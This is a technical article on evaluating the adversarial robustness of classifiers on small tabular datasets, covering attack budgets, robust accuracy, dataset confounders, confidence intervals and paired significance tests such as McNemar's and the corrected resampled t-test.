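# Comparing the adversarial robustness of classifiers on small tabular datasets: the effects of dataset size and dimension

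## What is measured, and on which datasets

A tabular classifier reads one row of a table and predicts which of a fixed set of classes the row belongs to. The columns it reads are its features. These classifiers help diagnose illnesses, detect fraud and spot intruders on computer networks, and in some of these settings people have a reason to fool them. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within set limits, so that the classifier gets it wrong. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) give the example of a fraud detector that lets a payment through once the amount goes from 100 to 101 euros.

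Researchers compare classifiers by how well their predictions withstand such changes, often on small tables with a few hundred rows (n) and three to several dozen feature columns (d). Both n and d affect a classifier's robustness score regardless of its own merits, so scores from different tables are hard to compare.

The limits on the attacker take the form of an attack budget, ε: the largest change the attacker may make to a row. For a classifier f and a row x whose true class is y, a changed row x′ is an adversarial example if

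$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \ne y.$$

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. Two norms matter most here. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, so a limit of ε lets every feature change by up to ε at the same time. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change in one feature leaves less room for changes in the others.

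### One row, worked through

A change of 1 means something different in each column of a table, so researchers usually rescale the data first. They subtract each column's smallest value and divide by its range, which puts every feature between 0 and 1. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) do this in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, as do Vos and Verwer (2022) in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*. Vos and Verwer point out that the attacker's budget then becomes a fraction of each feature's range. For example, an invented payment might have an amount of 900 euros (range 0 to 2,000), an account age of 3 years (range 0 to 10) and 24 transfers by the account's owner that week (range 0 to 40). Rescaled, the payment becomes (0.45, 0.30, 0.60). A budget of 0.1 under L∞ lets the attacker change the amount by up to 200 euros, the account's age by up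 to a year and the number of transfers by up to four.

Suppose the classifier adds the scaled amount to the scaled number of transfers, subtracts the scaled account age, and flags the payment as fraud if the total exceeds 0.60. The total is 0.75 and the payment is fraudulent, so the classifier is right. To avoid the flag, the attacker must lower the total by 0.15. Changing each scaled feature by 0.05 is enough, which gives an amount of 800 euros, an account age of 3.5 years and 22 transfers. The total is then exactly 0.60, so the classifier no longer flags the payment.

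No smaller L∞ change would alter the classifier's prediction. The row's robustness radius, meaning the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction, is therefore 0.05 under L∞. The same change has a straight-line length of 0.05 × √3, or about 0.087, which is the row's radius under L2. An attacker limited to changes of size 0.06 can therefore alter the prediction if size is measured under L∞, but not if it is measured under L2.

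The example is also slightly unrealistic, because nobody can make an account half a year older on demand. If the account's age can't change, the other two features must each move by 0.075. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 33 of the 53 attack studies they reviewed restrict which features may change, and the benchmark TabularBench discards adversarial examples that break such rules. Most comparisons of robust decision trees let the attacker change every column.

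### From rows to a score

Now put the payment in a test set of ten, six of them legitimate and four fraudulent. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test rows that the classifier gets right; say it gets nine. At ε = 0.1 the attacker can turn four of those nine, ours included, into errors. Robust accuracy is the share of test rows that the classifier gets right under every change the budget allows, so here it is 5 out of 10, or 50%. With m test rows, and r(x) for the robustness radius of row x,

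$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(x_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ r(x_i) > \varepsilon \,\big].$$

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that work. If the attacker targets only the nine rows that the classifier got right and succeeds on four, the rate is 4 out of 9, or 44%, and robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate. Dyrmishi and colleagues instead calculate robust accuracy by dividing by the number of adversarial examples generated. For these nine attacks, that would give 5 out of 9, or 56%, which is six points higher than under the first definition. Comparing two papers therefore requires checking which denominator each one uses.

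The majority baseline is the accuracy of always predicting the most common class. In the invented test set it is 60%. No attack that changes the features can lower it, because the rule ignores them. At ε = 0.1 this rule is more accurate than the classifier with 90% clean accuracy. The baseline also helps in judging clean accuracy. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) reports the majority share of each of its four benchmark datasets, and in one of them, ijcnn1, 90% of the rows belong to one class. Chen and colleagues' attack-resistant trees reach 95.9% clean accuracy on ijcnn1, about six points above the baseline.

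Some papers report the average robustness radius instead. Chen and colleagues attack only the rows a model classifies correctly, continue until every attack succeeds, and compare the sizes of the changes required. On the diabetes dataset, the smallest sufficient L∞ change averages 0.060 for an ordinary decision tree and 0.203 for their robust one. The two averages cover different rows, however, because the ordinary tree classifies 74.7% of the test set correctly and the robust tree 68.8%. An average also doesn't show how many rows can be successfully attacked within a given budget ε. Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, reject the measure because it assumes that an attacker can alter any feature freely and with equal ease. Their own experiments give every feature the same ε, so the objection partly applies to them too.

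Vos and Verwer measure the robust accuracy of a single decision tree with an exact attack, which is guaranteed to find an adversarial example if one exists within the attacker's budget. This is possible because a tree has a limited number of end points, or leaves, each with a fixed prediction. For each test row, they check every leaf the attacker could reach and count an error if any of them predicts the wrong class. An attack without this guarantee may miss adversarial examples, so its estimate of robust accuracy can be too high but never too low.

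### Two methods on two tables

Suppose one team tests method A on a table of 300 rows and 4 columns and reports a robust accuracy of 78%. Another team tests method B on 50,000 rows and 50 columns and reports 64%. The 14-point difference does not show that A is more robust, because the datasets also differ in the number of rows (n) and columns (d). Both n and d are confounders, meaning properties that affect the score and vary along with the method being compared.

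The obvious remedy is to run both methods on both tables. Suppose A then scores 78% and B 74% on the small table, while A scores 60% and B 64% on the large one. Most of the original gap came from the tables. The rest is an interaction, meaning that the gap between two methods depends on a property of the dataset. A leads by four points on the small table and trails by four on the large one, so which method is more robust depends on the kind of data.

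In published results, the gap in robust accuracy between ordinary and robust trees varies widely from one dataset to another. Vos and Verwer's 2020 paper introduces GROOT, an algorithm for growing robust trees, and compares it with ordinary trees on fourteen datasets at ε = 0.1. On haberman, a table of surgical patients, both kinds of tree have a robust accuracy of 72.2%. On breast-cancer, the ordinary tree gets 34.1% and the GROOT tree 92.6%. These two datasets can't show whether dimension explains the difference, because breast-cancer has ten times as many columns as haberman but also nearly twice as many rows, and its columns measure different things.

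Missing results can also confound comparisons. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) covers six datasets and cuts the bigger ones down to 10,000 rows. Some methods, chiefly the tree learner TREANT, still could not finish in time on the three largest, so the study omits them there. Averaging each method's scores over the datasets it completed would therefore compare TREANT on small datasets with its rivals on both small and large ones.

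### The datasets in use

Most attack studies use very few datasets. Of the 53 studies in Dyrmishi and colleagues' systematic review, 12 use one dataset, 22 use two, and 19 use three to six. Of the 61 datasets used in total, 32 appear in only one study (the review's summary gives 34), and five appear in more than four. The number of features ranges from 8 in a phishing dataset to 24,222 in a collection of Windows malware. Because the studies share so few datasets, a reader comparing two attacks will often have to account for differences between the datasets they were tested on.

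The review leaves out papers mainly about defences, which excludes most work on robust decision trees. The evaluations in that work are better in one respect, because they tend to use more datasets and to reuse the same ones. Vos and Verwer used fourteen in their 2020 paper and eight in their 2022 paper, and Chen and colleagues used eleven for their boosted trees. But many of these datasets are small, and Vos and Verwer concede that nobody collected them with adversarial attacks in mind. Seven of the commonly used datasets are listed below, with the robust accuracy of GROOT trees for reference.

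| Dataset | Rows (n) | Features (d) | Majority baseline | GROOT robust accuracy, L∞, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| haberman | 306 | 3 | 73.5% | 72.2% |
| blood-transfusion | 748 | 4 | 76.2% | 76.9% |
| diabetes | 768 | 8 | – | 72.7% |
| breast-cancer | 569 | 30 | – | 92.6% |
| ionosphere | 351 | 34 | 64.1% | 87.2% |
| spambase | 4,601 | 57 | – | 87.4% |
| cylinder-bands | 277 | 37 | 57.8% (of 540 rows) | 66.4% |

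The row and feature counts come from Vos and Verwer. The baselines come from four entries in the public repository OpenML: *haberman* (OpenML, 2014), *blood-transfusion-service-center* (Yeh, 2015), *ionosphere* (OpenML, 2014) and *cylinder-bands* (Evans, 2016). A dash marks a dataset for which neither Vos and Verwer nor Chen and colleagues print the class shares next to their results. This omission matters because readers need the class shares to compare a result, such as the robust accuracy of 72.7% on diabetes, with the accuracy of a constant prediction.

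On haberman and blood-transfusion, ordinary trees do as well as GROOT trees, but the scores are within about a point of the majority baseline. Vos and Verwer suggest that these datasets have useful features whose values lie more than 0.1 apart, farther than the attacker can shift them. A simpler explanation is that the trees learned little beyond predicting the majority class, so an attacker could hardly lower their scores.

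The same dataset name can refer to different tables. The breast-cancer table in Vos and Verwer's 2020 paper has 569 rows and 30 features. Chen and colleagues and *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) use a different one, with 683 rows and 10 features. Cylinder-bands has 540 rows on OpenML, of which 263 have missing values. The remaining 277 match Vos and Verwer's count, and the majority share among them may not be 57.8%.

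Reported feature counts can also overstate the number of useful features. OpenML includes the class column in its total, so it lists haberman with four features instead of three and ionosphere with 35 instead of 34. One of ionosphere's 34 features is zero in every row. In blood-transfusion, the total volume of blood donated is always 250 c.c. times the number of donations, with donations ranging from 1 to 50 and volumes from 250 to 12,500 c.c. These two columns are identical after scaling, so the dataset has only three distinct features even though d is 4. An attack that changes only one of the two columns produces a record that no real donor could have.

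Small tables are also common outside research on attacks. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) found that among the most-used fifth of OpenML's datasets in November 2026, more than half had fewer than 1,000 rows.

### How rows and columns reach the score

The number of rows and columns can change a measured robust accuracy by five routes.

- **Test-set noise.** A fifth of haberman is about 61 rows, so a single row moves robust accuracy by 1.6 points, against 0.1 points for a fifth of spambase.
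- **Training data.** The rows left over for training limit how well a method can place its decision boundary, and some methods need more of them than others.
- **The meaning of the budget.** Under L∞ the longest straight-line move an attacker can make is ε√d, which at ε = 0.1 comes to 0.17 on haberman and 0.75 on spambase.
- **The best possible score.** Where rows of opposite classes lie so close together that their permitted changes overlap, no classifier can get both right under attack, and the resulting accuracy ceiling depends on how densely n rows fill d dimensions.
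- **The strength of the attack.** Larger tables tend to come with larger models, against which an exact attack can take too long to run, and the weaker attack that replaces it may make a classifier look more robust than it is.

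## Why a small test set gives a noisy robust accuracy

Researchers usually report robust accuracy to estimate how a classifier will do on new rows, such as next year's patients. The test set is a sample of such rows, and another sample of the same size would have given a different score. On small tables, this sampling noise is often larger than the gap between the methods being compared.

### The standard error

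Take one trained classifier and one attack budget. Let p be the classifier's robust accuracy over all possible rows. Score a test row 1 if it counts towards robust accuracy and 0 if it doesn't. The score has mean p, and because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, its square also has mean p. Its variance is therefore p − p², or p(1 − p). If the m test rows are independent draws, their scores add up to a total with variance mp(1 − p), and dividing the total by m divides the variance by m². The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured robust accuracy and p, is then

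$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured score. Holding out a fifth of haberman's 306 rows, rounded up, gives a test set of 62. If p is 0.7, the standard error is √(0.21/62), or 5.8 percentage points, and the interval is about ±11 points. For the same p, the interval is ±7.7 points with 137 test rows and ±0.9 points with 10,000.

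The error is proportional to 1/√m, so halving it requires four times as many test rows. Narrowing the haberman interval to ±1 point would require about 8,100 test rows, more than 26 times the size of the whole dataset.

### The Wilson interval

The usual interval substitutes the measured score for the unknown p in the standard error and treats scores from repeated samples as following a symmetrical bell curve. Both approximations are poor when m is small or p is close to 0 or 1.

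Suppose a classifier's true robust accuracy is 98% and a researcher tests it on 62 rows. The chance that it gets all 62 right is 0.98⁶², or about 29%. If it does, the measured robust accuracy is 100% and the estimated standard error is zero, so the 95% confidence interval contains only 100% and excludes the true value. An interval that should exclude the true value 5% of the time therefore excludes it at least 29% of the time.

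The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, avoids this problem. It contains every value of p that lies within z standard errors of the measured score p̂, where the standard error comes from p itself instead of from p̂. Squaring that condition gives (p̂ − p)² ≤ z²p(1 − p)/m, and solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2m} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{m} + \dfrac{z^2}{4m^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{m}}, \qquad z = 1.96 \text{ for } 95\%.$$

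The second term under the root keeps the width above zero even when p̂ is 0 or 1. For 62 correct rows out of 62, the interval runs from 94.2% to 100%, which includes the true 98%. For 43 correct rows out of 62 (69.4%), it runs from 57.0% to 79.4%, compared with 57.9% to 80.8% for the usual interval. With 10,000 rows and a score of 70%, the two intervals agree to within about a hundredth of a percentage point.

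The majority baseline on haberman, 73.5%, lies well inside the range from 57.0% to 79.4%. A measured robust accuracy of 69.4% on 62 rows is therefore compatible with a classifier that is several points better than this baseline or one that is far worse.

### Why robust accuracy is often noisier than clean accuracy

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half. A useful classifier's clean accuracy is often close to 1, and an attack lowers it towards one half, where the same number of test rows gives a wider interval.

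| Test rows (m) | Interval at p = 0.5 | at p = 0.7 | at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | ±12.4 points | ±11.4 | ±5.4 |
| 137 | ±8.4 | ±7.7 | ±3.6 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | ±0.9 | ±0.4 |

If a classifier has a clean accuracy of 95% and a robust accuracy of 60%, the robust score has 2.2 times the standard error of the clean one. Measuring the robust score as precisely as the clean one would take five times as many rows. The robust score is sometimes the less noisy of the two, as when clean accuracy is 70% and robust accuracy is 20%.

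Robust accuracy can also be more sensitive to small shifts in the test rows. In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) trained ensembles of seven trees on three datasets, some with an ordinary learner and some with TREANT. Their attacker could alter a single feature by a fixed amount, and they computed robust accuracy exactly. They then made 100 new versions of each test set by replacing every row with a random nearby point.

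On the diabetes dataset, which has about 154 test rows, each replacement could differ from the original row by up to 0.04 in any scaled feature. Over the 100 versions, the ordinary ensemble's robust accuracy ranged from 63.0% to 70.1%, a difference of eleven rows, and its clean accuracy ranged from 68.8% to 72.7%, a difference of six rows. Across the three datasets, at the largest distances tried, the range was typically 4 to 7 points for robust accuracy and 1 to 4 points for clean accuracy.

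The standard error formula can't explain this, because both scores on the diabetes dataset are about equally far from one half. A plausible reason is that learners tend to place the decision boundary where there are few rows. If the boundary then shifts slightly, few rows change sides, but more rows move into or out of the attacker's reach, because the edge of the region within reach passes through denser parts of the data.

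The experiment's design also makes this result more likely, because Calzavara and colleagues kept only versions on which the classifier's clean accuracy stayed roughly the same. Some of the change in robust accuracy is also a consistent drop rather than random scatter. On cod-rna, a table about RNA sequences, the ordinary ensemble had a robust accuracy of 68.6% on the original rows. With replacements up to 0.04 away, no version scored higher, and the lowest scored 65.0%.

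Near neighbours are also not equivalent to a fresh sample. For 154 new patients, the interval around a robust accuracy of 71% would be ±7 points. This 14-point width is larger than any of the ranges on the diabetes dataset.

Calzavara and colleagues propose a stricter score, resilience, which counts a row only if the classifier is robust on it and no attack can change the prediction at any nearby point. For the TREANT ensemble on diabetes, robust accuracy is 71.4%, while the resilience they could prove for points up to 0.01 away is 66.2%. Resilience guards against a lucky placement of the test rows, but it is still estimated from 154 patients, so it needs its own interval.

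### One row in 137

In 2019, Chen and colleagues tested boosted trees of various sizes on a version of breast-cancer with 137 test rows. Two of their clean accuracies, 0.978 and 0.985, differ by only one correct row (134 and 135), though reporting three decimal places makes them look distinct. Their 95% Wilson intervals overlap, at 93.8% to 99.3% and 94.8% to 99.6%. The usual normal-approximation interval for 134 correct rows would extend to 100.3%, which is impossible for an accuracy.

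Other differences in the same paper also amount to only a few test rows. In the main comparison of boosted trees on breast-cancer, the robust version scores 0.978 and the ordinary one 0.964, a difference of two rows. Both kinds of random forest score 0.993, with one error each. On ionosphere, a single robust tree gets 69 of 70 test rows right and an ordinary tree gets 65. Chen and colleagues suggest that robust training may sometimes raise clean accuracy because it avoids splits in crowded regions and makes the tree more conservative. That may be true, but differences of four rows on ionosphere and about one on breast-cancer are weak evidence for it.

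The evidence on robustness is much stronger. On the breast-cancer dataset, the smallest L∞ change that makes a single tree misclassify an example averages 0.173 for the ordinary tree and 0.463 for the robust one. A row or two could not produce a gap that large.

### Attacking only some of the test rows

Attacks can take far longer than ordinary predictions, so researchers often run them on only part of the test set. The m in the standard error is then the number of rows attacked. Chen and colleagues attacked up to 100 rows on small datasets and 5,000 on most of the larger ones. HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset, has 500,000 test rows, so attacking 5,000 of them uses one row in a hundred and makes the standard error ten times what it would be on the full test set.

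Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, show how much a small test subset can matter. They studied image classifiers whose predictions come with a certificate, which guarantees, with a small chance of error, that no change to the image up to a stated size alters the prediction. They certify each image by classifying 50,000 noisy copies of it, which takes about 12 seconds with the standard method and 26 with their own. At that rate, one processor would need about 33 or 72 hours per model to certify all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They therefore used 200 images for their main CIFAR-10 results, and later certified some of the models on 500 images and on all 10,000.

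| Images certified | Standard method, tuned | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 79.0% | 78.5% |
| 500 | 82.1% | 82.3% |
| 10,000 | 82.7% | 83.4% |

These figures are for the lowest of four noise levels. They give accuracy at a certified radius of zero, so they are closer to clean accuracy than to robust accuracy. Across all four noise levels and three training recipes, every score was lower on the 200 images than on the 500, by 0.9 to 5.0 points, with an average of about two. In the table above, which method ranks first also depends on which images are used.

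Chance alone could easily produce such shifts. With p at 0.827 and 200 images, the standard error is 2.7 points, so a score 3.7 points too low is not unusual. Lyu and colleagues report a standard deviation of only 0.7 points beside the 79.0%, but that is the spread over three training runs tested on the same 200 images, so it leaves out the noise from the choice of images. Because the methods share those images, their scores tend to rise and fall together, which helps when comparing them. McNemar's test, covered in the next section, uses this.

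Subset sizes are also easy to misreport. Lyu and colleagues point out that the released code for the standard method certifies 500 images, although the method's original paper describes certifying the full test set.

A researcher who can't attack every row can still measure clean accuracy on all of them. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of 10,000 rows right, and an attack succeeds on 40 of 200 rows chosen at random from the correctly classified ones. The attack success rate is 20%, so the estimated robust accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, with a standard error of about 2.5 points. Estimating robust accuracy from only 200 random rows of the whole test set would give a standard error of 3.2 points.

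### Test rows, training rows and random seeds

Everything so far concerns one trained classifier. A claim that one method is more robust than another is about learning algorithms, and a learning algorithm produces a different classifier from each training set. Some algorithms also make random choices, such as which rows and columns are used to train each tree in a random forest. Researchers control these choices with a number called the random seed.

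Eve and colleagues separate the sources of variation with a standard identity. Write g for the trained classifier and p_g for its true score, which here is its robust accuracy. For a score that averages zeros and ones over m test rows, the identity becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \mathbb{E}_g\!\left[\frac{p_g(1-p_g)}{m}\right] + \mathrm{Var}_g(p_g).$$

The first term is the noise from testing on only m rows. The second is the variation in true robust accuracy from one trained classifier to the next. A Wilson interval reflects only the first. If the true robust accuracy of trees trained on haberman averaged 70% and varied between training sets with a standard deviation of 3 points, a score on 62 rows would have a standard deviation of 6.5 points, compared with 5.8 from the first term alone. The first term shrinks as the test set grows, so the second makes up a larger share of the total.

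The random seed affects both terms because it changes how good the classifier is and which test rows it gets wrong. Researchers often retrain a model with several seeds on one fixed split and average the scores. This reduces the variation from the seed, but Eve and colleagues point out that it doesn't reduce the variation from the choice of test rows. If the training algorithm is deterministic, as many single-tree learners are, ten runs on the same split give the same score.

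### Averaging over several splits

To reduce the noise from the choice of rows, researchers divide the dataset in several ways. A hold-out split is one division into training rows and test rows. Repeated cross-validation trains and tests on many different splits and averages the scores. If K scores each had variance σ² and were independent, their average would have variance σ²/K. Scores from the same dataset are correlated, however. Their sum contains K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, each equal to τ, so dividing by K² gives the formula that Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio published in 2003:

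$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar R_K) = \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\tau = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right), \qquad \rho = \frac{\tau}{\sigma^2}.$$

As K grows, the variance falls toward a lower limit of σ²ρ. Nadeau and Bengio suggested approximating ρ by the share of rows set aside for testing. This value would be correct if the result on a test row did not depend on which rows the classifier was trained on.

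With 20% of haberman set aside for testing, a single split has a standard error of 5.8 points. Averaging over five random splits reduces the error to 3.5 points and averaging over twenty reduces it to 2.9, but no number of splits brings it below 2.6. A researcher who treated twenty splits as independent would report 1.3 points, less than half the true figure. Nadeau and Bengio proved that no linear or quadratic combination of the individual test results, including the spread among the K scores, gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of the mean score in general. The corrected t-test, covered in the next section, relies on Nadeau and Bengio's rough value of ρ.

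The splits are correlated because every row does two jobs. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, give each row i a testing weight v_i, its share of all the test results, and a training weight w_i, its share of all the training. To a first approximation,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar R_K) \approx \sigma_V^2\sum_i v_i^2 + \sigma_T^2\sum_i w_i^2 + 2\gamma\sum_i v_i w_i.$$

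Here σ_V² measures how much rows differ in how hard they are to classify, σ_T² measures how much they differ in their effect on the trained classifier's quality, and γ is the covariance between the two. An unusual patient in haberman affects every split, either as a test case or as a training case. The theory applies to any score that averages results over rows, including robust accuracy under an exact attack.

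The sums of squares are smallest when all rows have equal weights. K-fold cross-validation gives them equal weights by cutting the dataset into K parts and testing on each part once. Random splits test some rows more often than others. After five random splits with 20% of the rows set aside each time, a row has a 33% chance of never having been tested, so about 100 of haberman's 306 patients would be missing from every test set. By the formula, the variance due to the tested rows is then 1.8 times as large as under five-fold cross-validation, which needs the same number of training runs. After twenty random splits, it is 1.2 times as large as under a single five-fold run.

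This approximation leaves out the joint effects of several rows. O'Connell and Speiser note that these effects grow when a prediction depends on only a few training rows, as it does in a deep decision tree.

### How much repeated splitting helps

Given the rough value of ρ, the first few splits should provide most of the benefit. Eve and colleagues tested this with a measure they call the sample gain, which is how many times larger a single split's test set would have to be to match the precision of K splits. A gain of 5 means that the K splits are as precise as one split with a test set five times as large.

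Measuring the gain requires knowing each trained model's true score, so small study sets were drawn from very large pools of data, and a large reserved portion of each pool was used to find the true scores. The main simulation was a regression task with 1,000 training rows and 20% of each study set reserved for testing, repeated 1,000 times. After 200 splits, the gain was 4.8 for ridge regression, 4.9 for the ExtraTrees tree ensemble, about 10 for a small neural network and 15 for random features.

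The two lower figures match the theory. With ρ at 0.2, the gain after K splits should be K/(1 + 0.2(K − 1)), which is 4.9 at K = 200 and never exceeds 5. A gain of 5 corresponds to testing on every row in the dataset. Methods with higher gains produce noticeably different models from different training sets, so their errors on the same row partly cancel when averaged, and further splits keep adding information.

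Eve and colleagues used up to 20 splits on real data for two tasks, detecting cancer in images of lymph-node tissue and predicting star ratings from Yelp reviews, and found gains of up to about 11. If a gain of 11 carried over to robust accuracy on haberman, the interval of ±11 points would shrink to about ±3.4.

There are reasons to doubt that it would. The study measured performance without an attacker, and none of its real datasets was tabular. Gains were also lower when training data was very scarce, in simulations with 5 to 100 labelled rows. The measure also subtracts each model's true score, so it captures only the noise from the test rows, not the variation in quality between trained models.

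The gain from extra splits could be small or large for robust accuracy, depending on why rows fail under attack. Some rows are so close to the opposite class that almost no classifier could withstand an attack on them. Extra splits would repeat the same failures on these rows, so the gain would stay low. Other rows are vulnerable only because a threshold in one particular tree happens to fall near them, and those failures would average out across splits.

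Researchers can check which case they are in after a few splits. Eve and colleagues take the rows tested in both of two splits, calculate the correlation between the two models' errors on them, and multiply it by the share of rows set aside for testing. They call the result the redundancy. Twenty splits should give a gain of about 4 if the redundancy is 0.2, and about 10 if it is 0.05. The calculation works for any score that averages over rows, so researchers could also apply it to results under attack.

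Stratifying the splits, so that every test set has the same mix of classes, can also reduce the noise. It made little difference for the image models that had learned the task well. But one model had learned almost nothing and often predicted the same class for nearly every image, so its accuracy depended on that class's share of each test set. Stratifying halved the variance of its accuracy on a single split. It may similarly help with trees on haberman and blood-transfusion, which score close to the majority baseline.

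Repeated splitting can also change which method comes out ahead. With 3,000 Yelp reviews for training, the language model XLM-RoBERTa usually beat another, BERT, on a single split. But XLM-RoBERTa sometimes failed to learn and scored very badly, so its average score was slightly lower. BERT came first in 24% of runs that used a single split and in 56% of runs that averaged 20 splits.

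## Testing whether two methods differ on one small dataset

A significance test produces a p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least as large as the measured one if the two methods were equally good. By convention, researchers call a gap significant if p is at most 0.05. The test should use the noise in the gap itself, which can be much smaller than the noise in either score.

### Why pairing helps

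Suppose a researcher attacks methods A and B on the same 62 test rows. A's robust accuracy is 72.6% (45 rows) and B's is 61.3% (38 rows). Their Wilson intervals, 60.4% to 82.1% and 48.8% to 72.4%, overlap widely, but comparing the intervals treats the two scores as if they came from separate samples of patients.

A paired comparison uses the same test rows, splits and budget for both methods, though the attacker may choose a different change against each classifier. Rows that both methods get right or both get wrong don't affect the gap in robust accuracy. If method A alone is robustly correct on b of the m test rows and method B alone on c, the gap is (b − c)/m. When the methods are equally robust, its standard error is about √(b + c)/m. With b = 8 and c = 1, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for two separate samples.

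A paired test needs fewer rows than an unpaired test only if the two methods tend to fail on the same rows. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, simulated the opposite case, in which each algorithm made more errors than the other on a different half of the population. An unpaired test then underestimates the noise and can produce too many false positives. With real learning algorithms, Dietterich found that the unpaired test had an acceptable false positive rate but missed many real differences.

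### McNemar's exact test

McNemar's test applies this cancellation to one trained classifier from each method. The exact version has four steps.

1. Train A and B on the same training rows, then attack both on every test row at the same budget.
2. Count the rows in each cell of a two-by-two table:

| | B robustly correct | B not robustly correct |
|---|---|---|
| **A robustly correct** | 37 | 8 |
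| **A not robustly correct** | 1 | 16 |

3. Set aside the 53 rows on which the methods agree. This leaves b = 8 rows in A's favour and c = 1 in B's.
4. Treat each disagreement as a fair coin toss, since equally robust methods should win equally often. Calculate the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction:

$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}, \quad \text{capped at } 1.$$

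Nine fair coin tosses have 512 equally likely outcomes. One contains no wins for B and nine contain exactly one, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × 10/512, or 0.039. The difference is significant at the 5% level even though the two Wilson intervals overlap.

An approximate version of the test compares (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c) with 3.84. Here the value is 4.0, which gives a p-value of about 0.046. The exact version is easy to calculate for small tables, so there is no reason to approximate it.

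The exact test also works when the paired units are repeated runs rather than rows. Eve and colleagues used it on their repeated runs comparing BERT with XLM-RoBERTa, to test whether 20 splits ranked the two models correctly more often than five did. The ranking was correct only with 20 splits in 20 runs and only with five splits in seven runs, which gave p = 0.019, although the separate confidence intervals overlapped.

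### The smallest detectable gap

The p-value from k disagreements is smallest when all of them favour the same method, which gives p = 2 × (1/2)ᵏ. This is 0.0625 for five disagreements and 0.031 for six, so a method must be ahead by at least six rows to reach the 5% level. Six rows is a gap of 9.7 percentage points on a test set of 62 rows and 4.4 points on one of 137.

These minimums apply only if the weaker method never wins a row. Each row it does win raises the required gap.

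| Rows only B gets right | Rows only A must get right for p ≤ 0.05 | Gap on 62 rows | Gap on 137 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9.7 points | 4.4 points |
| 1 | 8 | 11.3 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 10 | 12.9 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 15 | 16.1 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 23 | 21.0 | 9.5 |

Many published differences on small tabular datasets are too small to be statistically significant. Chen and colleagues tested robust and ordinary trees on ionosphere, and their clean accuracies differ by four rows out of 70, so the p-value cannot be below 0.125. On breast-cancer, their boosted trees differ by two rows, so the p-value cannot be below 0.5.

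A large gap can be detected even on a small test set. On Vos and Verwer's breast-cancer table, GROOT trees had a robust accuracy of 92.6% and ordinary trees 34.1%. On a test set of 114 rows, a fifth of that table, the same scores would differ by 67 rows. Even if the ordinary tree were right on every row that the GROOT tree got wrong, p would be less than one in a billion.

### Comparing methods over several splits

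McNemar's test compares two trained classifiers. Dietterich points out that it does not measure how the result would vary with another training set or random seed. A researcher who wants to compare the learning algorithms can retrain both on each of K splits and record d_k, the difference in robust accuracy on split k.

The ordinary paired t-test divides the average difference by s/√K, where s is the standard deviation of the K differences. When the splits share rows, the differences are correlated, and s/√K underestimates how much the average varies. Dividing by √K is correct only for independent differences, and the correlation also pulls the differences closer together, which makes s too small.

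Like an average score, the average difference has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K), while s² averages σ²(1 − ρ). Dividing one by the other shows what to multiply s² by:

$$\frac{\rho + (1-\rho)/K}{1-\rho} = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, use their rough value of ρ, the test set's share of the rows, to turn the last term into n_test/n_train. Their corrected resampled t-test is

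$$t = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\dfrac{1}{K} + \dfrac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)s^2}}, \qquad K-1 \text{ degrees of freedom}.$$

With ten splits and 20% of the rows in each test set, the factor is 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary test, so the correction divides the t-value by √3.5, or about 1.9. Suppose A leads by an average of 5 points and the ten differences have a standard deviation of 6 points. The ordinary test gives t = 2.64 and p = 0.03, and the corrected test gives t = 1.41 and p = 0.19.

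Without the correction, a researcher could make almost any gap significant by running more splits. In this example, 100 splits with the same average and spread would raise the ordinary t-value to 8.3, but the corrected one only to 1.6. A worked example in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) has 50 splits with 10% test data and an average lead of 2.5 points, which gives an ordinary p-value of 0.000055 and a corrected one of 0.091. More rows do help, because they reduce the spread of the differences. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) notes that the corrected t-value grows with the square root of the number of subjects.

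An alternative to the corrected test is one based on five repetitions of twofold cross-validation, which Dietterich recommended for algorithms fast enough to run ten times. Each run trains on half the rows, which is 153 on haberman. Nadeau and Bengio found that this test detected fewer real differences than their own tests, even when they discarded 40% of the data for theirs.

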